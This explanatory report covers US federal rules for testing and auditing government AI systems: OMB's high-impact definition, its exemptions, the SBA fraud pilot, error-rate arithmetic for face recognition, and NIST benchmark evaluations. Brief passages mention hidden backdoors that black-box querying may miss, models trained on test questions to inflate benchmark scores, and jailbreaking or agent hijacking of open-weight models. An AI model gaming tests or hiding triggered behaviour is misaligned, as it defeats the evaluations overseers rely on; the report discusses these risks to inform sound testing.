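# Audits, Testing and Risk Assessments of US Government AI Systems: Who Carries Them Out, How Often, and What Is Published

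## Which government AI systems must be checked, and under what rules

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect invasive bullfrogs, estimate veterans' risk of suicide, and answer questions about government services through chatbots, among many other tasks (Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*). Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, not counting those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Most of these uses face only ordinary federal rules, such as those on privacy and computer security. A smaller group, the "high-impact" uses, must also go through checks specific to AI, including testing and a written impact assessment. The White House budget office writes the rules for those checks, and each agency applies them to its own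 systems.

Fraud detection is one use that might need these checks. The Small Business Administration (SBA) handed out pandemic relief through the Paycheck Protection Program and a disaster-loan program. In January 2026 it signed a $300,000 contract with the data-analysis company Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot. In July SBA (2026) announced a new phase, in which Palantir's software would help staff identify, investigate and help prosecute fraud in those programs. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers tied to $10 billion in suspected fraud. That figure covers the whole crackdown and does not show how many of the suspensions, if any, began with a flag from the software.

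If the software flags an honest borrower, she will want to know who tested it, when, and what they found. She may also want to know how often it is wrong about loans like hers, and whether anyone read her file before the agency acted.

Federal AI policy requires SBA to have answers to most of those questions only if the use is high-impact, and government officials disagree about whether it is. In September 2026 SBA's inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency but legally separate from its management, concluded that the fraud pilot fits the definition. SBA managers had told the inspector general's staff that the pilot did not fit, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent," according to the advisory quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was also missing from SBA's public list of AI uses.

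### Where the rules come from

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. The order set principles for trustworthy AI in government and started the use case inventory, a yearly public list of each agency's AI uses. In the same month, the AI in Government Act became law. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the president's policies on how the government is run, to write AI guidance for agencies. OMB had still not done so in 2022, when Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act. That act also made the yearly inventory a legal requirement, as FedScoop noted in its coverage of the Small Business Administration. In late 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required OMB to write minimum practices for managing risk wherever the government's AI affects people's rights or safety.

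OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024. It sorted risky uses of AI into two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting," and told agencies to meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. On April 3, 2025, OMB, under its new director, Vought, replaced it with M-25-21, the memorandum now in force. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), as the new memorandum is titled, merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI. In the White House announcement (2025), Lynne Parker of its science office promised that the revised policies would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions." Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI.

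The new administration kept much of the system of checks. Friedler, who worked on the Biden memorandum, and Selbst find the continuity more striking than the differences. Agencies must still follow minimum practices or stop using the AI. But OMB removed election and voting infrastructure from its list of uses presumed to be risky, along with many uses in education, such as software that detects cheating. It also removed the replication of a person's likeness without consent, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two texts practice by practice and finds that OMB dropped the duty to give public notice in plain language and the right to opt out of some AI decisions. OMB also added an exemption for pilots. The new memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, although the December 2024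 deadline under the old one had already passed, as FedScoop pointed out at the time.

M-25-21 was still the controlling text in the autumn of 2026. On August 27, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued guidance on using AI in hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) tells agencies to follow M-25-21 wherever the two differ. SBA's inspector general applied OMB's definition a month later, and no amendment is known as of December 2026. OMB also issued a separate memorandum on buying AI, which requires vendors to document how they trained and evaluated their models, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. That memorandum covers contracts, not the high-impact category.

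Congress required the inventory by statute, but the minimum practices rest on a memorandum, and a future OMB director could rewrite them without a vote in Congress, as Vought did. The borrower in the example also cannot enforce these practices, because Vought states that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public."

### What counts as high-impact

Federal rules apply to each AI use case, meaning an agency's use of AI for one specific purpose. The same software can therefore be high-impact in one office but not in another.

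Vought defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- people's ability to get essential government services;
- people's health and physical safety;
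- the safety of the public, or vital infrastructure;
- assets of strategic importance, such as very valuable property and information that is sensitive or classified.

So for each use, an agency must decide whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action, and whether that decision or action has a serious enough effect on something in the list. For a suspended loan, the second question is easy to answer, and nearly all the argument is about the first.

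The rules apply only to software that counts as AI. OMB includes every kind of machine learning and adds that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify." Friedler and Selbst stress this point because some consequential government tools are plain statistical formulas. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, sorts patients by risk using a set of logistic regressions (a standard method for estimating the probability of an event). But OMB excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. A fraud screen that learned from past cases therefore counts as AI, while one that simply rejects every loan dated before the company existed does not, even if its mistakes cost borrowers just as much.

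OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, so that agencies don't have to start from scratch each time. They include patient diagnosis and treatment, risk assessments of people by law enforcement, immigration and travel approval, hiring and firing in the federal workforce, and decisions on loans and benefits. The entry on benefits names "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services," which considerably helps SBA's inspector general.

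An agency with a high-impact use must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. **Pre-deployment testing.** Measure how the system performs, in conditions like those of real use, before putting it to work.
2. **AI impact assessment.** Set out in writing the system's purpose, data, likely effects, costs, review and accepted risk.
3. **Ongoing monitoring.** Keep testing the system and reviewing its effects once it is in use.
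4. **Human training.** Teach operators to interpret the output and manage the risks.
5. **Human oversight.** Keep people able to intervene and accountable for the result, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Remedies or appeals.** Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. **Public feedback.** Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take account of what they send in.

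If the agency does not comply, it must safely stop using the AI.

### Who applies the rules and who watches

OMB writes the policy and can call for an agency's records, but the agency's Chief AI Officer does the daily work of setting up the process for identifying high-impact uses, keeping the inventory, tracking exceptions and overseeing compliance. The officer must also promote the adoption of AI. A White House fact sheet that MeriTalk quoted in April 2025 described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy." An officer who can delay a system may therefore also depend on its launch to succeed in the job. An agency may give the title to somebody who already has another job, such as the chief information officer, and Langevin found that some officers have unrelated duties and little staff.

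The inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are outside that chain of command. An inspector general must keep both the agency head and Congress informed of problems. SBA's inspector general issued 25 audit reports with 123 recommendations, on all subjects, in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA’s Office of Inspector General and Its Relationship with Congress*. GAO audits agencies for Congress. In May 2026 it recommended that SBA establish policies and procedures for its inventory reporting. SBA had published its first inventory only that March, although it had used a machine-learning tool against pandemic-loan fraud since at least 2021. Inspectors general and GAO publish findings and recommend changes, but they cannot order an agency to switch a system off. The agency head or Congress decides what to do.

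### The ways out

An agency can lawfully avoid some or all of the seven practices in several ways, some of which produce much less paperwork than others.

The first is a determination, an official's written finding that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses does not meet the definition of high-impact. None of the seven practices then apply to that use. The official notifies the Chief AI Officer, who must give the finding to OMB on request and may overturn it at any time.

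The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more practices for a high-impact use, which remains classified as high-impact. The officer must first assess the risks of that specific system and conclude in writing that the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer cannot delegate the decision, must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. According to Brookings, OMB kept this process from 2024 and added a requirement to disclose waivers publicly.

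Agencies must publish a summary and justification for both determinations and waivers. But an agency has to do much less to make a determination than to issue a waiver, and a determination removes more requirements. An agency with a troublesome system and a plausible argument that it falls outside the definition therefore has good reason to try a determination first.

Pilots are exempt if they meet four conditions:

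- the program is limited in scale and duration;
- the Chief AI Officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks that certification centrally;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
- the agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

SBA called its fraud project a pilot. The third condition for the pilot exemption requires an opt-out only "when possible", and no agency will let suspected fraudsters opt out of a fraud check. The condition therefore gives no protection here, although a mistaken flag can do harm. The remaining conditions are limited scale, limited duration and the officer's certification, and the first two are hard to claim after the July announcement of a wider deployment. In any case, the managers reportedly told the inspector general that the use was not high-impact,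 which would mean it did not need the exemption.

The remaining exits belong to national security, and people often run them together although each removes a different duty.

| Who or what is outside | Duty that falls away | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, including intelligence offices inside civilian departments | Classifying uses as high-impact, the seven practices, reporting of determinations and waivers, and the public inventory | Other parts of M-25-21, such as having a Chief AI Officer; OMB encourages them to adopt the practices voluntarily |
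| AI that forms a component of a national security system, at any agency | All of M-25-21 | Separate national security policies |
| The Defense Department | Listing individual use cases in the public inventory | The seven practices, for high-impact AI outside its intelligence elements and national security systems |

A national security system is, roughly, a computer system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. If a military hospital uses AI to help diagnose patients, and the software is not part of such a system, the Defense Department has to test it and write an impact assessment, as a civilian agency would, but no public inventory entry shows that the software exists. National security systems have separate policies. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 pressed national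 security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, while guarding the most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

M-25-21 also does not govern AI that agencies use for basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop an application for the agency itself.

### What "principal basis" means in practice

OMB does not define "principal basis," but it gives some hints. The phrase is "*a* principal basis," so a decision can presumably have more than one. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But according to a footnote in M-25-21, AI may be part of the process for making a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it.

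The fullest official attempt to define when AI is a principal basis for a decision is Kupor's guidance, which covers only hiring. Kupor presents it as OPM's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and not as an OMB ruling. His test is what actually justifies the decision. A signature at the end is not enough, but if an official independently reviews the underlying record, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own judgment justifies the result and the AI is generally not a principal basis.

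Carry that test over to the loan officer. Imagine that the software gives each loan a fraud score from 0 to 100.

If SBA automatically suspended every borrower who scored above 90, the score would clearly be the basis for the suspensions. But an officer might instead see the score, open the file, compare the payroll records with the tax filings, find that the company had no employees, and write the decision from those documents. By Kupor's reasoning, the score would not be a principal basis in that case, because the records would support the suspension without it.

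The same officer might instead get eighty files a day, glance at each one and copy the software's explanation into the box marked "reason." Kupor treats this as high-impact, even though on paper a human still read a score beside other evidence and decided. When an official's recorded reason "merely restates the AI-generated rationale" and the official hasn't checked it against the application, the AI has supplied the justification. Kupor also considers a score likely to be a principal basis for the decision if nobody can trace it back to the applicant's own answers and the agency's adopted criteria, whether or not a human certifies it.

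A score that decides only which files get opened is harder to classify. Suppose officers have time to investigate one loan in a thousand, and the software picks which one. The officers then investigate independently, so the score plays no part in any finding of fraud, but it is the only reason this borrower was investigated and her neighbor was not. Whether the use is high-impact depends on whether opening an investigation is itself an "action" with a significant effect on the borrower, or whether only the finding of fraud counts. A hold on her account or a demand for five years of records would seem significant enough. OMB's list supports treating the use as high-impact, because it includes the *detection* of fraud separately from the adjudication of penalties. Kupor's treatment of a comparable hiring tool points the other way. Software that checks a candidate's file for missing papers before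 a job offer is generally not high-impact, provided that staff verify any flag against the source documents before they remove anyone from consideration.

Kupor's test is sensible but hard to apply in practice. To find out whether officers really exercise independent judgment, somebody has to count how often they depart from the score, or have a second group decide the same files without seeing it. That is testing and monitoring, which the agency no longer has to do once it has found that the use is not high-impact. Kupor partly addresses this by attaching conditions, including sampling to check that the AI's summaries are accurate, and by advising agencies to revisit a finding if tests or audits show that the human review is not working. But he also says he does not intend to impose requirements stricter than M-25-21, so an agency that ignored the sampling would only be going against advice.

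The wording of the presumption is also a problem. OMB presumes a use to be high-impact where AI "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" in one of the listed fields. Taken literally, the presumption applies only after the agency has decided that AI is a principal basis, which is the question the presumption should help answer. An agency that reads it this way could decide informally that its tool is not a principal basis, conclude that the presumption never applied, and publish nothing. Under Kupor's better reading, a use in a listed category is high-impact until the agency documents facts that show otherwise.

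### The 110 uses that agencies ruled out

Agencies listed 110 uses in the 2025 inventory as presumed high-impact but found not to be, according to FedScoop's analysis. That is about one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact, which numbered roughly 430, or 12 percent of the inventory. The 110 include only the findings that agencies disclosed under that label, so they leave out uses that never reached the inventory, such as SBA's fraud pilot.

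The comparable share in 2024, for rights- and safety-impacting uses together, was 16 percent. The fall since then is weak evidence that agencies are narrowing what they count as risky. The number of uses in the risky categories rose, from about 340 to 430, but the whole inventory grew faster, by nearly 70 percent. NASA alone added about 400 entries, largely research projects that it had not reported before, which lowered the percentage.

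The agencies' reasons for the reclassification are more troubling than the totals. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who studied the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. "To me, that's extremely narrow as a definition," she said. Sorelle Friedler, the computer scientist who wrote the history of the memoranda with Selbst, thinks the phrase makes little technical sense because most consequential systems combine software with a human who reads its output. She suspects it confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she considers much easier to determine.

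The Trump administration inherited the phrase "principal basis", which Langevin shows was already in M-24-10's definition of rights-impacting AI. How freely agencies rely on it may have changed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, observed in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that agencies have often reasoned that a tool cannot be high-impact if it does not directly make the decision. That reasoning is wrong under M-25-21, and Kupor also rejects it in his guidance.

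A narrow definition is defensible. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argues that agencies have been too cautious, treating any AI in hiring as high-impact and then avoiding it. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* criticizes the government for taking 87 days on average to hire someone, but that figure covers the whole hiring process, so it doesn't show how much time the checks take or how much the AI would save. Friedler's wider test would also cover many harmless tools, such as software that drafts a job advertisement or finds a missing form, because they are part of a decision-making process. A full impact assessment for each would take up the time of the few people qualified to examine a system that scores applicants, and small agencies would be affected most.

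That argument works much better for drafting tools and statistics about completed hiring than for software that evaluates individual people. Anex-Ries singled out OPM's view that AI that summarizes an applicant and recommends what to do about her is generally not high-impact. Such a recommendation will "pretty logically" have a large bearing on who gets the job, he said, and the high-impact label does not forbid the tool but only requires the safeguards. Kupor makes the same point about the label, which weakens the claim that agencies need a narrow definition in order to adopt AI at all. If one of the seven practices truly obstructs the work, the agency can seek a waiver, which leaves the other six in place and makes a named official responsible for the decision.

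SBA agreed in September to all six of its inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. FedScoop's list of the recommendations did not include reclassifying the fraud pilot.

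## What testing a government AI system involves

Pre-deployment testing is the first of OMB's seven minimum practices. A test measures how a system performs and compares the result with a stated threshold. For example, a test can refute the claim that a piece of software flags no more than one legitimate loan in 200. To test the claim that the software helps officers find fraud, someone must first define how much help is enough.

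An assessment evaluates the test results along with the system's purpose, costs and likely effects, and an official then decides whether to go ahead. An audit is an examination by a body outside the chain of command that runs the system, and auditors might not do any testing themselves. If SBA's inspector general asks to see the fraud pilot's test results, that is audit work. If the inspector general's staff run a thousand old loans through the software and count the mistakes, they are conducting a test as part of an audit. A sales demonstration in which the software catches ten well-known frauds is not a test, because nobody counts the honest loans it would also have flagged.

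Agencies also use the word "testing" for checks that do not measure a system's mistakes about people. In the 2024 inventory, they reported a stage of development for each AI use, and one stage meant that the system was "currently undergoing functionality and security testing," according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Such tests check whether software runs as designed and whether intruders can break into it, so a fraud screen could pass both and still flag hundreds of honest borrowers.

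OMB leaves nearly all of the test design to the agencies. Vought requires pre-deployment testing and risk mitigation plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes," but he doesn't specify an accuracy figure or which errors to count. Agencies must have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that "is not performing at an appropriate level," and each agency decides what level is appropriate. A single government-wide figure would make little sense, since an error rate that is harmless in a search for invasive bullfrogs could be fatal in a screen for suicide risk. But OMB could have told each agency to write down its own pass mark before testing, and it didn't. An agency can therefore plausibly claim to have complied if it measures a system's accuracy without ever saying what result would have been too low.

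### Designing the test

The tester has to begin by stating the task narrowly. "Detect fraud" is too vague to establish what a right answer looks like, so a better statement would be "flag loans to companies that had no employees when they applied, for an officer to review." The narrow statement also limits what a good result can justify, because doing well at picking files for review is not evidence that the software can safely suspend borrowers by itself.

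The tester then needs cases with known answers, which should resemble those the system will handle in use. These are hard to get for fraud, because an agency mostly knows the truth about loans it has investigated, and it investigated the ones that looked suspicious. A test built from those files leaves out the frauds that nobody noticed and includes too few ordinary loans. The agency could have officers investigate a random sample instead, but they would spend most of their time on honest borrowers.

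Face recognition software needs to be tested on the kind of photographs it will be used on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards, has tested this software for many years. Its 2019 report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, used frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam photos and "wild images," NIST's term for uncontrolled pictures. A police unit that works from store-camera stills would learn little from the mugshot results alone. It also can't rely on software that scores the quality of each photo to predict which searches will fail. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, an article by Singal (2026) in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that tests by NIST, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the UN refugee agency found that poor scores do not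 always predict matching failures.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the software is looking for something rare. If one loan in a hundred is fraudulent, software that flags nothing is right 99 percent of the time. Testers therefore count false positives (honest loans flagged) separately from false negatives (fraudulent loans missed). Most such software gives each case a score, and the agency chooses the cutoff above which a case is flagged. A higher cutoff produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. A useful pass mark has to limit both, because any vendor can meet a limit on just one by moving the cutoff.

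The agency should set the pass mark before it sees the results. Otherwise, people who want to launch the system could see a miss rate of 18 percent and then set the limit at 20 percent. The performance of the existing process is a sensible pass mark. If officers working without software already catch 80 percent of one kind of fraud, a tool that catches 70 percent needs some other advantage, such as speed or fewer false accusations.

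Testers also need to break results down by group, because a good average can hide bad results for some of the people affected. OMB does not mention group results in its paragraph on pre-deployment testing, but in its monitoring rules it tells agencies to look for effects that may violate civil rights laws. An agency would struggle to find those effects without a baseline error rate for each group.

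The testing described so far covers only the software. Most federal systems give their output to an employee, who may correct the software's mistakes or be misled by them. To find out which, the agency can have some staff decide a set of cases with the tool and others decide the same cases without it. Researchers call the difference in results "uplift." *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) announced a draft guide on measuring it, published in November 2026 and open for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the federal government's current term for "artificial intelligence," though some experts find it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

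Finally, the tester has to record the exact software version, its settings, the cutoff and the date of the test. OMB's definition of a significant modification depends on whether a change makes earlier evaluations misleading. Nobody can judge that without knowing which version the earlier evaluations covered.

### A worked example: searching for a face

Face recognition software does two jobs. In one-to-one matching, it compares a traveler's face with the photo in her passport. In one-to-many matching, it compares a face with everyone in a file, or "gallery." Suppose an agency uses one-to-many software to look for wanted people. The numbers in this example are invented.

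The software wrongly returns a match in 0.1 percent of searches for people who are not on file. The agency runs 50,000 such searches and 100 searches for people who are on file, and the software finds 95 of those 100 people. We assume that each wrong match produces one lead.

| Who the search is for | Searches | Leads |
|---|---|---|
| People not on file | 50,000 | 50, all false |
| People on file | 100 | 95, all true |

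The agency gets 145 leads, and 50 of them, about a third, point to the wrong person. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that its software is wrong in only one search in a thousand. The share of false leads is much higher because searches for people who are not on file outnumber searches for people who are by 500 to one.

The share of leads that are wrong is *fA* / (*fA* + (1 − *m*)*B*), where *f* is the false positive rate, *m* is the share of people on file whom the software misses, *A* is the number of searches for people not on file, and *B* is the number of searches for people on file. To calculate this share, the agency needs *A* and *B* as well as the two error rates, but a laboratory can supply only the error rates.

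| Change to the example | False leads | True leads | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| The software finds all 100 people on file | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| The false positive rate falls by half, to 0.05% | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 1,000 searches are for people on file, and it finds 950 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 20 searches are for people on file, and it finds 19 | 50 | 19 | 72% |

Finding every person on file would hardly reduce the share of wrong leads. The best software already comes close to finding everyone. In July 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of people on file in NIST's one-to-many test, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the same as in the example, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). With those error rates, about a third of the agency's leads would still be wrong.

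An overall rate of 0.1 percent can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 searches concern members of one group, for whom the false positive rate is 0.3 percent, while the rate for everyone else is 0.05 percent. The first group gets 30 false leads, and the other 40,000 searches produce 20. The total is still 50, but the first group accounts for a fifth of the searches and three-fifths of the false leads. In its 2019 work on demographic differences, NIST looked for this kind of gap by choosing a cutoff that gave white men a fixed false positive rate, such as 0.3 percent, and comparing error rates across groups.

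A larger gallery also makes false matches more likely. If each photo on file has a small chance *p* of wrongly matching the face in question, the chance of at least one false match among *N* photos is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly *Np*. With 12 million photos, keeping the false positive rate at 0.1 percent requires *p* to be about one in 12 billion. An agency that doubles its gallery and leaves the cutoff alone should expect about twice as many false leads. These figures are approximate because the comparisons are not fully independent and some algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the gallery.

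All of this assumes that the software returns no candidates when no score is high enough, but many investigators use it differently. Grother, who runs face recognition tests at NIST, distinguishes "lights out" identification, in which the system alone determines the result, from investigation, in which it returns a ranked list for a person to review. His slides show a search that returns eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. An agency that reviews only scores above 3.0 would look at one face, and would miss the right person if he were the second candidate, who scored 2.998. Reviewing the whole list would give the agency a chance of finding him, but most or all of the eight faces would be the wrong person.

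An investigator's list therefore contains false candidates on every search, and the outcome depends on the reviewer. If analysts reviewing the 145 leads reject 40 of the 50 false ones and wrongly reject 5 of the 95 true ones, they pass on 100 leads, of which 10 are wrong. If they instead accept every lead, all 50 false ones go forward. The software's published error rates would be the same in either case.

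### Testing a system the agency cannot see into

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies that keep the code, the model and the training data secret. Vought says that an agency without access to these "must use alternative test methodologies", such as querying the service and observing its outputs, or giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results.

An agency that tests a system by querying it chooses the cases, keeps the right answers to itself and sees every output. It can change one detail in an application, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the answer changes. But it learns only about the inputs it tries, so even with thousands of ordinary queries it would probably miss a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. The vendor can also replace the model behind the service after the test without telling the agency, unless the contract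 requires notice. And each query gives the vendor a copy of a test question, which the vendor could later use in training.

Sending a batch of data to the vendor makes sense when outsiders cannot query the system or when the agency has a very large number of cases. The agency then has to trust the vendor's account of how it ran the test. A careless or dishonest vendor could use a better version than the one it sells, rerun cases that went badly or leave out files that the software failed to read. The agency can reduce this risk by withholding the correct answers and asking for the raw output on every case and a count of failures, which together are much stronger evidence than an average accuracy figure from the vendor.

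To test face recognition, NIST has developers submit their algorithms as compiled libraries, which it can run but not read, built to an interface it specifies. This lets NIST keep its test photos in-house and developers keep their code private. Few agencies could do the same for a large chatbot, which may need the vendor's own data center to run.

These methods are of little use if the developer has trained the model on the test. OMB recommends that agencies buying AI check for "overfitting to known test data" and make sure that vendors do not rely directly on test data in training. An overfitted model has learned the peculiarities of certain examples. Vought explains in a footnote that such a model can "appear accurate in tests" while doing worse in the real world.

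That warning is one of OMB's procurement recommendations, which agencies are "encouraged" to follow where practicable. It is not one of the seven minimum practices, so an agency could rely on a vendor's scores on public test questions without breaking an explicit rule. The obvious safeguard is to keep some questions secret, and a federal test from 2026 shows how much the choice of questions can affect results.

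### Tests of general-purpose models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that evaluates the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of its work to date carries the older name.

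In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the overall set beforehand, so it could not drop a benchmark because of the result. Two of the nine were not public, including PortBench, CAISI's own software test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

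DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two non-public benchmarks show wide gaps:

| Benchmark | Available to the public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 60% | 44% |
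| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | No | 63% | 46% |

This does not prove that DeepSeek trained on public test questions. The non-public tests may demand different skills, and both models score above 90 percent on easier tests, which leaves little room for a gap. DeepSeek also chose which results to report, which could make a model look better even without overfitting. Whatever the explanation, the scores a vendor selects give an agency buying software only weak evidence about tasks the vendor did not select.

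CAISI combined the nine results using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equals one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI estimated the abilities that best fit the right and wrong answers, then put them on a scale where each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

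CAISI gave all the models the same supporting software and limited how much text they could process on the longer tasks. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it thinks the likely cause is differences in instructions, supporting software and text limits. To check its setup of DeepSeek's model, CAISI reproduced the company's own result on one of the science benchmarks. An agency that tests a product through a purchased service should run a similar check, because a setup error could cause a low score.

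CAISI has since tested other Chinese models. In July 2026, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, appeared potentially more resistant than comparable Chinese models to jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and to hijacking of AI agents. NIST added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can still get around its safeguards. The result is therefore much more useful to an agency worried about hostile prompts from the public than to one worried about a person who controls the server. In a later evaluation that concentrated on hacking, NIST found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, with a score of 32 percent.

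CAISI's mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, emphasizes national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and competition with foreign developers. CAISI did not set out to decide whether a federal office should use these models, and its results rank them against one another without setting a pass mark for use. A benefits office could not learn from the results how often a model misstates a filing deadline.

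The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys shared goods and services for the government, runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try out models from different companies. GSA says the platform lets them find solutions "prior to making procurement decisions," and it includes an AI Evaluation Suite. In March 2026, GSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed to develop ways of testing performance, security and functionality "within real-world user workflows," according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). They also planned guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools that agencies could use afterward. MeriTalk reported that CAISI would select and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing itself.

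This agreement is the most relevant federal plan for testing general-purpose models at work, but it is a plan for methods. NIST lists it among the center's publications, and the list includes no test results from USAi.

### Tests of face recognition

NIST's face recognition program is older and much larger. It runs continuously, and a developer may submit a new algorithm as often as every four months (NIST 2016, page last updated in 2025). Developers decide when to submit and often submit prototypes, so an agency has to check that the algorithm NIST tested is the one in the product it is buying.

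The newest one-to-many test used a gallery of 12 million identities, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor that announced "top results" in it that August. An agency could not easily assemble a test that large for a single purchase. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the accuracy gaps between leading products were narrowing and that vendors were competing on scale and on matching faces in profile. In *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (2026), Singal wrote that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had climbed quickly up the one-to-many rankings by mid-September.

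A product's rank depends on which ranking a buyer consults. In one-to-one face matching, the leader changes from benchmark to benchmark, and performance differences between demographic groups have persisted, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). In NIST's tests of software that estimates age from a photo, the order changes with the ages that matter most, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age limit the software has to enforce, according to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026). A store checking for buyers under 21 and a website checking for users under 13 could reasonably choose different products from the same results.

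In October 2026 NIST introduced a requirement that new entrants to its one-to-many face recognition evaluation first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. Meeting the requirement does not certify an algorithm for police or border work, and NIST leaves that decision to the agencies.

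NIST tests algorithms on stored photographs, so it cannot measure what happens when a traveler looks away from the camera. To measure that, an agency has to test the cameras and the algorithm together, with live people, in the place where it plans to use them. Even then, volunteers may behave differently from people in a police search, who have not agreed to take part.

### What an agency still has to find out for itself

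A general-purpose model is only one part of the system an agency uses. The agency also adds instructions, connects its own documents and decides what staff will see. If a benefits chatbot searches an outdated manual, even the best model may give the wrong answer. Face recognition results similarly depend on the camera, the gallery of photos being searched, the cutoff score for a match and the analyst. OMB requires agencies to test the use case, which includes all of these parts.

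OMB also wants agencies to avoid duplicating work. Vought tells them to reuse "assessments of AI performance" and to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. Sharing makes sense for evidence that is general and expensive to produce. An agency with blurrier pictures can rule out an algorithm that does badly on NIST's clear mugshots without running its own test, but it still needs to test one that does well.

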